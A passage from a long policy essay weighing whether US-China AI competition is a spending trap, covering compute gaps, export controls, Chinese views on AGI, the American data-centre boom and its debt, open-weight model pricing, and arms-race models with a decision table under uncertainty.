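| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | $139 billion | About $800 billion |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |
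| Annual recurring revenue from AI models | $10.7 billion | Roughly ten times as much, from OpenAI and Anthropic alone |
| Capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts |

The last row understates the gap because it includes data centres that do ordinary computing on ordinary chips. At a conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

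DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave investors similar figures in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript. He said his company had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth or less of what the American leaders had. According to ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the talk, he thought DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind and was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the Americans' compute. Liang attributed even the gap in talent to this shortage, because researchers with fewer chips can try fewer experiments. Li and Wen (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that one of DeepSeek's investors confirmed the transcript, but another Chinese outlet, Huxiu, warned that it was produced by software and might contain wrong numbers.

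A laboratory with a twentieth of the compute would need five years for a training run that takes its rival three months. Chinese laboratories have stayed close by needing less compute for the same result. Many of their models use only part of the network for each word they process. The laboratories also save memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually lowers quality somewhat. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported Chinese efforts to distill their models on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of the progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations.

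AI spending is still a light burden on China's economy, at about 0.7 percent of output, compared with about 2.5 percent in the United States. China could more than triple its spending before reaching the US share, so if anyone in Washington were trying to exhaust China through AI, they would not be succeeding.

### Does anyone in Beijing call it a trap?

No Chinese leader appears to have said in public that the United States is trying to lure China into overspending on AI, though Chinese military analysts had applied the same idea to the Third Offset by 2017. Leaders could suspect this without saying so, but nothing on record shows that they do.

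The nearest official statement is the stock phrase that China will not enter an AI arms race with other countries. Qi Haotian, a scholar at Peking University, quotes it in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of essays on Chinese and American AI from Tsinghua University. The phrase is a promise about China's own conduct and does not address American motives. Qi doubts that it describes what is happening. He thinks neither country will hold back on military AI, and that both may end up having "won the race but lost security".

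Chinese academics are freer to speculate than officials, and some think the Americans are wasting their money. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets economic planners, compares American AI companies to Daoists seeking immortality. In a September 2025 essay, which he presents in English in *China's AI Strategy*, he argues that the companies are waiting for a sudden leap to godlike intelligence that may never come. He expects the American bubble to burst before 2031. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University makes a milder case in the Tsinghua collection. He thinks the United States has concentrated its money and computing power on one technical path and would have trouble changing course if that path were blocked.

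Neither of them describes the American spending as a lure. Di says that Americans are afraid China will reach AGI first, which suggests that they really want it themselves. If the spending is a mistake, that is reason enough for China not to copy it. Di still wants China to spend money on subsidies to win foreign markets for its AI, "even at a loss if necessary".

Beijing probably has noticed one American lure, but that lure was meant to make China dependent on American technology. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, explained on television why Washington would let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20. He said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Officials in Beijing didn't have to guess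 at the motive, since Lutnick had stated it publicly. But taking this lure would mean spending less on Chinese chips, while being baited into a race would mean spending more.

### Chips, then money

A shortage of chips is a much better supported explanation. The United States imposed controls on chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Since the first controls, Chinese companies' spending has risen and fallen with their access to chips, which would not have happened if they were holding back out of caution. Rhodium found that Tencent's capital spending drifted down in 2025 because the company could not get enough chips. In 2026 Chinese factories produced more chips, access to Nvidia's H200 became easier, and spending jumped. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 126 billion yuan in the second quarter, 105 percent more than a year earlier, according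 to estimates by the investment bank Jefferies reported by the financial site JRJ.

The newest controls had an equally quick effect. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in South-East Asia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted these rentals too. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers.

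Money is a constraint as well as chips. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan left over after their investments in 2025, but a shortfall of 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train the largest models. By October, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026), four Chinese companies were raising more than $50 billion between them, much of it in loans and new shares. Chinese technology shares had fallen steeply since July, which made it harder to raise the money. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks finance will probably matter more than chips in the long run.

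The Chinese government can't produce advanced chips at will, but it could give the laboratories far more money. China's entire private investment in AI in 2025 was equal to less than a tenth of the national venture fund. The lack of chips explains much of why Chinese companies trail American ones, but it doesn't explain why the government has done so little to fund a race to the frontier.

A chip shortage also does little to explain how the government treated the H200, an older Nvidia chip that is still better than most Chinese ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that when Washington eased its ban on the chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and wanted to get there first, would have taken every chip it could get. China's leaders accepted slower progress in AI to build a domestic chip industry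 that will take many years to mature. They may also have feared that Washington would cut off supplies again, and the events of November 2026 suggest this fear was reasonable.

### A bet on adoption

China's leaders may think that using AI widely will benefit the country more than having the most capable models. The national AI plan of 2017 already emphasised industrial uses, five years before the United States restricted chip sales, so the restrictions cannot be the only cause of this preference. They probably strengthened it, because officials whose country can't lead at the frontier have good reason to argue that the frontier matters less.

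The bet suits China's strengths. Chinese factories had just over two million robots at work in 2024, compared with fewer than 400,000 in the United States. Chinese companies also make batteries, sensors and motors cheaply, which helps anyone putting AI into cars and machines.

It is less clear that China is ahead in adoption. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three surveys. In July 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. A March 2025 survey found almost equal rates in Greater China (56 percent) and North America (57 percent). Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. The surveys measured different things, and none measured whether users became more productive. Wages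 are also lower in China, so a company there saves less by replacing a worker with software.

A policy of adoption also does not rule out ambition at the frontier. Some Chinese scientists think that a machine has to act in the physical world to become generally intelligent. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in Wuhan, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, that pursues AGI partly this way. Work on robots can therefore serve both industrial policy and AGI research.

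### Do China's leaders believe in AGI?

Those who say that China is not racing point mainly to its leaders' beliefs. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke say that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close. These advisers see today's models as a promising step that will probably not be enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large state project to build AGI. In their view, the race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

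*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It notes that Chinese and American officials see similar stakes in quantum computing, fusion and space, even where their methods differ, but disagree about AGI. This also counts against the trap theory, since leaders who feared being baited into expensive technology races would presumably be wary of fusion and space as well.

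The main dissenter is Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation. He traces Beijing's interest in general AI from the 2017 plan, which mentions general AI models, through a research institute founded in Beijing in 2020 to pursue it, to programmes in Anhui and Shanghai. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China had to seize the initiative and "win the advantage" in AI. Johnson argues that the party wants both adoption and frontier research, and does not have to choose between them. In his view, adoption brings growth and public support, while frontier research makes China independent.

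Much of Johnson's evidence depends on how one Chinese term is translated. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean artificial general intelligence, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of question. The English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the PLA Daily article of January 2025, thinks most of the documents Johnson cites fit the second meaning better. A competition in Inner Mongolia for "general AI" applications, for example, was probably about general-purpose tools rather than superhuman AI. The same doubt applies to the Politburo's use of the term in April 2023. Xi's address two years later did not use it.

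Johnson is right that a government can want the best models without believing AGI is imminent, a point his critics sometimes overlook. Xi's words about winning the advantage are hard to reconcile with indifference to the frontier, even if he had ordinary AI in mind. Most of this debate also took place in 2025, before AI systems began to settle famous mathematical problems. If China's leaders doubted AGI then, they may doubt it less now.

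### The Chinese who are racing

Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has said the company was founded to explore what AGI is. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and named artificial superintelligence as the final goal.

DeepSeek is the most single-minded. Liang told his investors that the company would work only towards AGI and treat its consumer and business products as by-products. He expected AI agents to lead to models that keep learning after their training, and those models could then develop their own successors. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) had already reported in June that Liang repeatedly assured investors of his commitment to AGI, which makes the leaked transcript more credible.

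Liang also called restraint the core of his strategy, meaning commercial restraint. DeepSeek prices its services to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, although he thought it could charge more, and it chose not to compete hard for consumers in 2025. He believed that this restraint made AGI more likely, so DeepSeek is giving up revenue to compete in the race for AGI.

Other Chinese writers worry that the country is spending too little. A commentary published by Caixin Global in July 2026 argues that private investors put less into AI than would be good for society, because AI benefits the whole economy far more than it benefits the companies that build it. In the United States, an excited stock market makes up the difference. China has no such market, so the commentary argues that the state should fund data centres through banks and industrial policy, and accept that some of the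 money will be wasted. It concedes that the American boom may end in a crash, but argues that permanent backwardness is the worse danger for China.

This commentary treats even a bubble as useful, which is nearly the opposite of the trap argument that copying American spending would ruin China. It appeared in a leading business publication and suggests that at least part of China's economic debate is about how to spend more.

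### Could China be racing in secret?

China could conceivably be hiding an AGI project, as the Soviet Union hid a vast biological weapons programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that he cannot see into China's defence sector. Outsiders don't know even basic facts about the country's civilian infrastructure. Published estimates of its data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

A small secret project would be fairly easy to hide. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned 500,000. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would take 8 percent of that output, and few outsiders would notice the gap. But American companies are installing hundreds of thousands of chips at single sites, and each of their chips is considerably faster. A secret programme matching that scale would need a large part of China's supply, leaving the known laboratories even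 shorter of chips. It would also need many of those laboratories' researchers, and their colleagues would notice them leaving.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports are further evidence against a crash programme, as is the state's apparent preference for funding chipmakers over laboratories. But the government might be planning to build the chips first and race later, and nothing in its present policy rules this out.

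For now, China's companies and its government need separate explanations. The companies are racing as hard as their chips and finances allow, so they aren't refusing to race. The government could pay for a much larger effort, so it does seem to be declining to match the American one. Its interest in adoption, its doubts about AGI and its determination to make its own chips are enough to explain this. Fear of an American trap may have influenced some of these judgements, but they would make sense without it.

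### Why export controls make poor bait

American officials have blocked one way after another for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's AI chips, from buying them directly to renting computers in Malaysia. Their stated purposes are to keep the technology from China's armed forces and to preserve an American lead. If they had wanted China to ruin itself by overspending on AI, they could have let Nvidia sell Chinese companies as many chips as those companies could borrow money to buy.

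The controls do raise China's cost of matching the United States. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML that print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese factories can't buy these machines, so they use older ones and print each fine layer in several passes. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error. If a wafer costs 20 percent more to process and yields only half as many working chips, each working chip costs 2.4 times as much. The chips are also slower, so a Chinese company needs more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work.

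American policy is therefore responsible for part of what China spends on its chip programme. Chan says the controls of 2022 and 2023, along with earlier ones against Huawei, sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese state and pushed it into a much larger effort. This looks like a side effect, and perhaps an unwelcome one. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, in a market where Nvidia had once held at least 90 percent. The controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run, but Chan expects that they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. In that case, American companies would face a new competitor as well as losing a huge market.

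The controls have also reduced some Chinese spending on AI, which is the opposite of what a baiter would want. Tencent, for example, spent less when it couldn't get chips. If today's spending on AI turns out to be excessive, Chinese companies will have lost less than they would have in an open market, partly because Washington kept them from buying more chips.

### What the two governments told each other in 2026

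Chinese and American officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to resume government talks on AI.

The two presidents met again in Washington on 23–25 September. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that they said their countries should build on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", and that they agreed to work together against the misuse of AI. American officials said the new dialogue might include a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents.

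Nothing in this account commits either government to slow its research, spend less or reveal how much computing power it has, and neither side accused the other of setting a trap. Chinese complaints are usually about the idea of a race itself. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the June essays, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the idea leads officials to read even a rival's precautions as attacks. The White House has embraced that idea of a race, and called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

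The contest over chips continued after the September agreement. Less than two months later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and Tencent and Alibaba warned investors that their AI businesses would grow more slowly.

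## The American AI boom: could the United States be the one overextending itself?

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones, so if either country is ruining itself by overspending, it is more likely to be the United States. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. They plan to spend more than $740 billion in 2026, including about $220 billion at Amazon and up to $205 billion at Alphabet, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Forecasts collected by the bond manager PIMCO show the largest cloud companies spending about a quarter more in 2027.

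Those four companies and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Leases, some lasting 30 years, account for $1.3 trillion, and other orders for $1.9 trillion. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is only a rough guide, since each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money is not for data centres.

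American companies are outspending Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by nearly six to one, although the American economy is only about 1.6 times as large. Most of this spending probably has little to do with China. Microsoft and Alphabet would be trying to outbuild each other even if there were no Chinese AI companies. If the spending were a response to China, China would be getting an excellent cost-exchange ratio.

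### Who pays

The Soviet state spent about 15 percent of national output on its military, and Soviet citizens could not refuse to pay for it. The American AI boom takes about 2.5 percent of output, and most of the money comes from company profits and from shareholders and lenders, who expect a return and can refuse to invest more. The Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024.

Until recently, the big cloud companies could pay for most of their data centres out of what they earned. PIMCO estimates that capital spending will use about 94 percent of their operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, compared with 40 percent in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion.

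The companies are borrowing to make up the difference. By October, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), an account of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. Such debt made up about 31 percent of investment-grade bond issues outside the financial sector, up from less than 6 percent. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors placed orders for $125 billion, IESE Insight reports. The chips in today's data centres will be worthless long before some of the companies' debt comes due. Some of Meta's bonds run until 2065, and Alphabet has sold a 100-year bond, according to Rijo's *AI's debt bill* (2026).

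Ordinary Americans could still lose money in a crash. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve named pension funds, insurers, mutual funds and banks among those that might bear losses. The government is also paying indirectly, because it has to offer higher interest rates when investors lend to technology companies instead of buying government bonds. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) says this effect is already visible. The federal government owes the public more than $30 trillion, so a rate increase of a tenth of a percentage point would eventually cost it over $30 billion a year.

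Long contracts make it difficult for private investors to stop spending, although in theory they can stop sooner than a government whose generals and weapons factories depend on the money. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of computing commitments over about a decade, roughly 80 percent of which the company cannot cancel.

### DeepSeek R1 and the decision to build more

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research, salaries and chip purchases. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the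 largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing power, Nvidia's customers would buy fewer chips. But within weeks, four of those customers, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, had presented plans to spend roughly $320 billion in 2025, and they ended up spending much more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Likewise, if the computing needed for each task falls by 90 percent but people give AI 20 times as many tasks, total demand for computing doubles.

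Some of the American expansion was already under way. On 21 January, before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. But R1 gave supporters of the expansion a new argument. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said it showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI.

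R1 would have been a strange way to bait the Americans into spending more, because at first it suggested that they were spending too much. DeepSeek could hardly have predicted that they would respond to a cheaper model by building more data centres.

### How a free model can cost its rivals money

A company that develops a frontier model has to pay for years of research and a very expensive training run before the model earns anything. It recovers this money by charging more for each use of the model than it spends on computing. When another company releases a similar model with open weights, anyone with suitable chips can offer it to customers without paying to develop it. Competition then pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.

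Suppose an American company spends $10 billion developing a model. Customers use it for 10 billion tasks a year and pay $3 per task, of which $1 covers computing. The company earns $20 billion above its computing costs and makes a profit of $10 billion. A Chinese company then spends $1 billion on an open-weight model that is nearly as good, and cloud companies offer it for $1.20 per task. The American model is still better, but its owner has to cut the price to $1.80 to keep its customers. The American company now earns $8 billion above its computing costs, which leaves a loss of $2 billion.

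A model that cost the Chinese company $1 billion has made the American company's annual result $12 billion worse. The American company's customers have saved the same amount, so the United States as a whole is no poorer if they are all American. If half of the business comes from abroad, the country loses $6 billion. The lower price may also attract more use. The American company breaks even at 12.5 billion tasks a year and makes a profit of $6 billion at 20 billion.

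The American company's profit depends heavily on how quickly the free Chinese model arrives. If the company can charge $3 for a full year first, it makes its $10 billion. If the Chinese model arrives after three months, the company makes only $1 billion that year. It may then try to restore its lead by developing new models more often, at $10 billion each. If it does, the free model has acted as bait, drawing the company into spending more.

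Estimates of the American lead vary widely. Liang Wenfeng put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by Graylin, a technology executive who advises the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, puts the gap between the two countries at two to three months. Graylin says recent Chinese models cost developers about a tenth as much as American ones. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around more than most, so its rankings probably exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market.

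Many customers still pay extra for the best model. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2025 to almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, even though much cheaper Chinese models were freely available. OpenAI is doing worse, but *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) mainly describes a poorly received model and competition from Anthropic and Google, and the newest open model it mentions comes from Amazon. Chinese companies are therefore only one source of pressure on American prices.

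### Commercial rivalry or a plan?

Graylin attributes China's open-weight models to commercial competition. Alibaba released its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its technology. Alibaba has also been debating internally whether giving models away costs it too much revenue, a debate that would make little sense if the purpose were to hurt the United States. Graylin says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025.

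The shortage of chips is another reason for Chinese companies to let users run their models on their own machines, since a company can win users around the world this way without having enough chips to serve them itself. The low prices don't need a strategic explanation either. Chinese companies were already undercutting one another at home, and DeepSeek was recovering the cost of its equipment quickly even at low prices, so it was not sacrificing money to harm its rivals.

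The Chinese government could still use the open-weight strategy for its own purposes. It has pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, and Di Dongsheng, the Renmin University professor, wants subsidies to win foreign markets for Chinese AI. His aim is to gain customers. Open-weight models may impose costs on the United States, but no public evidence shows Chinese officials promoting them to make American companies overspend.

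### Is it a bubble?

In December 2025 the London think tank Chatham House published *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, which argued that language models were reaching a plateau and that their makers had no clear route to profit, since few users paid for the advanced versions. After a crash, American companies might raise their prices and turn to military contracts, leaving much of the world market to cheap Chinese models. Chatham House thought China would be less exposed because its AI companies had more varied sources of money and concentrated on practical uses.

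Progress in 2026 has made the claim about a plateau out of date. AI systems have settled famous mathematical problems and improved at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2.

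The doubts about profit have held up better. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Forlini reports that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's target. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion left, enough for almost three years at that rate. It was also having trouble raising another $20 billion. According to Global Rift, OpenAI would need annual revenue of nearly $200 billion by 2029 or 2030 to make a profit. Reaching that in four years would take growth of about 41 percent a year. That is slow for the industry, but OpenAI's revenue barely grew in the two months to the end of November.

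Anthropic is the best evidence that the United States is not overextending itself. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Most of its $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge that grew because the company had become more valuable. Its operations lost only $693 million in the first half of the year. Investors paid $81 billion for its shares in November, and by 4 December the price had risen 45 percent. But nearly a quarter of its revenue came from two customers, and by the time it sold those shares it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending.

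A rough calculation shows how much the industry still has to earn. If the $740 billion of assets that the four largest companies buy in 2026 last six years on average, they will lose about $123 billion in value each year. That is slightly more than the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it covers only one year of purchases. The comparison is harsh, because the data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers and improve advertising. But OpenAI and Anthropic have many other costs, so they can't spend all their revenue on data centres.

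Officials have become more worried. In February 2026, Federal Reserve economists were less concerned about technology companies' debt than about share prices (Ma, 2026). The November report said that investment might soon grow faster than it did in the telecommunications boom of the 1990s, and respondents to the accompanying survey named AI more often than any other risk. Makers of AI chips have guaranteed the resale value of chips that customers use as collateral for loans, and have invested in some of those customers. If demand falls, a manufacturer could lose sales, lose its investments and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time.

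Investors could lose a great deal without the United States becoming overextended, because a state is overextended only if its economy can't sustain its commitments. Global Rift compares the boom with Britain's railway mania, which ruined many shareholders but left the country with railways. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway lines, so the United States would keep less of lasting value, though the buildings and power connections would remain useful. A crash could cause a recession, but it would not resemble the Soviet burden, which lasted for decades and brought in no revenue.

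China might not gain much from such a crash either. Its AI companies are borrowing heavily too, and they want to sell to customers abroad, who would have less to spend in a global recession.

### Why fear of China has meant more spending

No American official or head of a leading AI company appears to have argued publicly that the United States should spend less on AI because American overspending benefits China. Graylin comes fairly close. He says the United States is pursuing, at excessive cost, a superintelligence that may never bring lasting dominance, while China makes reliable gains from ordinary uses of AI. But he does not hold public office, and he does not say that China lured the United States into this pursuit.

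Eisenhower could respond to his fear of overspending by cutting a budget he controlled, but a president in 2026 does not set Alphabet's budget. Most of the money is private, so nobody in Washington has to raise taxes or cut another programme to pay for the AI boom. The government mainly decides how easy it is to build, through permits, regulation and access to electricity. An official who helps the companies can claim to be strengthening the country at little public expense.

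Many people in Washington also came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Anyone who believes this will think wasting a trillion dollars is much less dangerous than coming second. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea through the Biden administration, which tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Several of Trump's officials rejected the idea, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction". They still wanted to win a race, but they defined victory as having the world run on American technology, which also required more data centres.

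AI companies have promoted the race argument for years, often while asking the government for money or policy changes. Transformer cites a report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every proposal it made, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

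The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

Transformer has its own point of view. One of the researchers behind its article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", and its main funder supports work on the risks of AI. But many of its examples come from public advertisements, testimony and official submissions that anyone can check. The article also accepts that some people who make the race argument believe it. The companies don't all want the same policy. Anthropic uses competition with China to argue for stricter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia uses it to argue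 against them.

The race argument probably affects what companies can get from the government more than how much they invest. Alphabet and Microsoft are building data centres because they expect to make money and fear losing customers to each other. Talk of competition with China makes building easier by helping them get permits and avoid regulation.

Suspicion of China has become an argument against restraint. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared alongside two Chinese scientists to call for more international cooperation on AI regulation, Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project accused him of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Kelly, whose advocacy group has received money from Meta, said China was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, the reverse of Eisenhower's accusation that Moscow was trying to make America spend too much.

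## What suspicion of bait does to models of arms races

A government can know what a rival wants and still not know what to do, as Schelling made clear in his answer about the nylon vest. Simple mathematics shows when suspecting bait should change the government's decision.

The best-known equations for arms races come from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who also pioneered weather forecasting. They describe how fast the military spending of two states, x and y, changes over time:

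dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each state spends more when its rival does, and k and l measure how strongly it reacts. The burden of its own spending holds it back, and a and b measure how much. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a state arm even if its rival were unarmed.

Spending settles at a steady level if ab > kl. If a and b are both 1, and k and l are both 1.2, then kl is 1.44 and spending grows without limit. If time is measured in years, both budgets eventually grow by about 22 percent a year, which is well within Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race.

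If the second state cuts its reaction, l, to 0.5 while the first changes nothing, kl falls to 0.6 and the spiral ends. If g and h are both 10, the first state's spending settles at 55 and the second's at 37.5. One side can therefore stop a runaway race without the other's consent, but it has to cut its reaction enough. At l = 0.8, spending still settles, but at the much higher levels of 550 and 450.

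Richardson's equations treat l, the strength of the second state's reaction to its rival's arms, as constant, so they don't explain why a state would refuse to react. They also can't separate suspicion from thrift. The second state's steady level depends on l divided by b, so a government that suspects bait and reacts less (a lower l) ends the spiral, as does one that cares more about the burden (a higher b). An analyst who sees only the budgets can't tell the two apart, which is why Eisenhower's motives are so hard to separate.

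Later theorists did consider deceit. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 2011, first published in 1985) includes strategic misrepresentation and imperfect intelligence among the uncertainties that complicate attempts to slow a race. To show what suspicion of bait would do, a model must include a government that can doubt what its rival is building.

### Adding doubt

Suppose a state learns of a rival's new programme. It thinks the capability is real with probability p, and it expects a loss of L if the capability is real and the state cannot counter it. The state can respond in three ways.

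| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the programme | pL |
| Build a cheap counter | k' + p(1 − s)L |
| Match the programme | c |

Here k' is the price of the counter, s is the share of the loss that the counter prevents, and c is the price of matching, which for simplicity prevents the whole loss. Matching is the best choice only if it beats both alternatives:

p > (c − k') ÷ ((1 − s)L) and p > c ÷ L.

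Let matching cost 60 and the counter cost 10. The next table shows which response is cheapest at each value of p.

| Situation | Ignore if p is | Counter if p is | Match if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 200, good counter (s = 0.8) | below 0.06 | above 0.06 | never |
| L = 200, weak counter (s = 0.4) | below 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.42 | above 0.42 |
| L = 1,000, weak counter | below 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.08 | above 0.08 |
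| L = 200, weak counter, matching earns back 50 | below 0.05 | never | above 0.05 |

With a good counter, matching is a waste even if the threat is certainly real, because the counter and the remaining loss add up to only 50. This was the logic behind the cheap Soviet answers to SDI. With a weak counter, matching makes sense once the chance that the threat is real reaches a little under half. If the possible loss is 1,000, matching makes sense even when the state thinks the programme is probably a bluff.

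Civilian uses have a similar effect. If they earn back 50 of the 60 that matching costs, matching ends up costing no more than the counter and protects better. If they earn back more than 60, the state should match even a programme it knows is fake. Companies that expect AI to pay for itself are in this position.

### Why the rival's wishes seldom matter

None of these formulas includes what the rival wants. Suppose the state learns for certain that its rival hopes it will overspend, but still thinks the capability is 60 percent likely to be real. With L at 200 and a weak counter, ignoring the programme costs 120, the counter costs 82 and matching costs 60. The rival will be pleased if the state matches, but matching is still the cheapest choice. Suspecting bait should change the decision only if it lowers p or raises c.

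Suspicion of bait lowers p only if a rival with a real weapon would be less likely than a bluffer to act provocatively. Suppose the state starts with p at 0.5 and then sees the rival advertise its programme in a way that looks designed to provoke. If a bluffer would always do this and a rival with a real weapon would do it half the time, p falls to 0.33. With L at 200 and a weak counter, the state should then switch from matching to the counter. But if both kinds of rival would advertise this way equally often, p stays at 0.5. When Schlesinger told Congress in 1975 that cruise missiles would force the Soviets to spend more on air defence, he gave them no reason to think the missiles were fake.

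Suspicion is much less useful when the potential loss, L, is large. If L is 1,000, the probability that the weapon is real, p, has to fall from 0.5 to 0.08 before the state should stop matching its rival. Few intelligence reports are good enough to justify that change, because the evidence would have to be 11 times as likely to come from a bluffer as from a rival with a real weapon.

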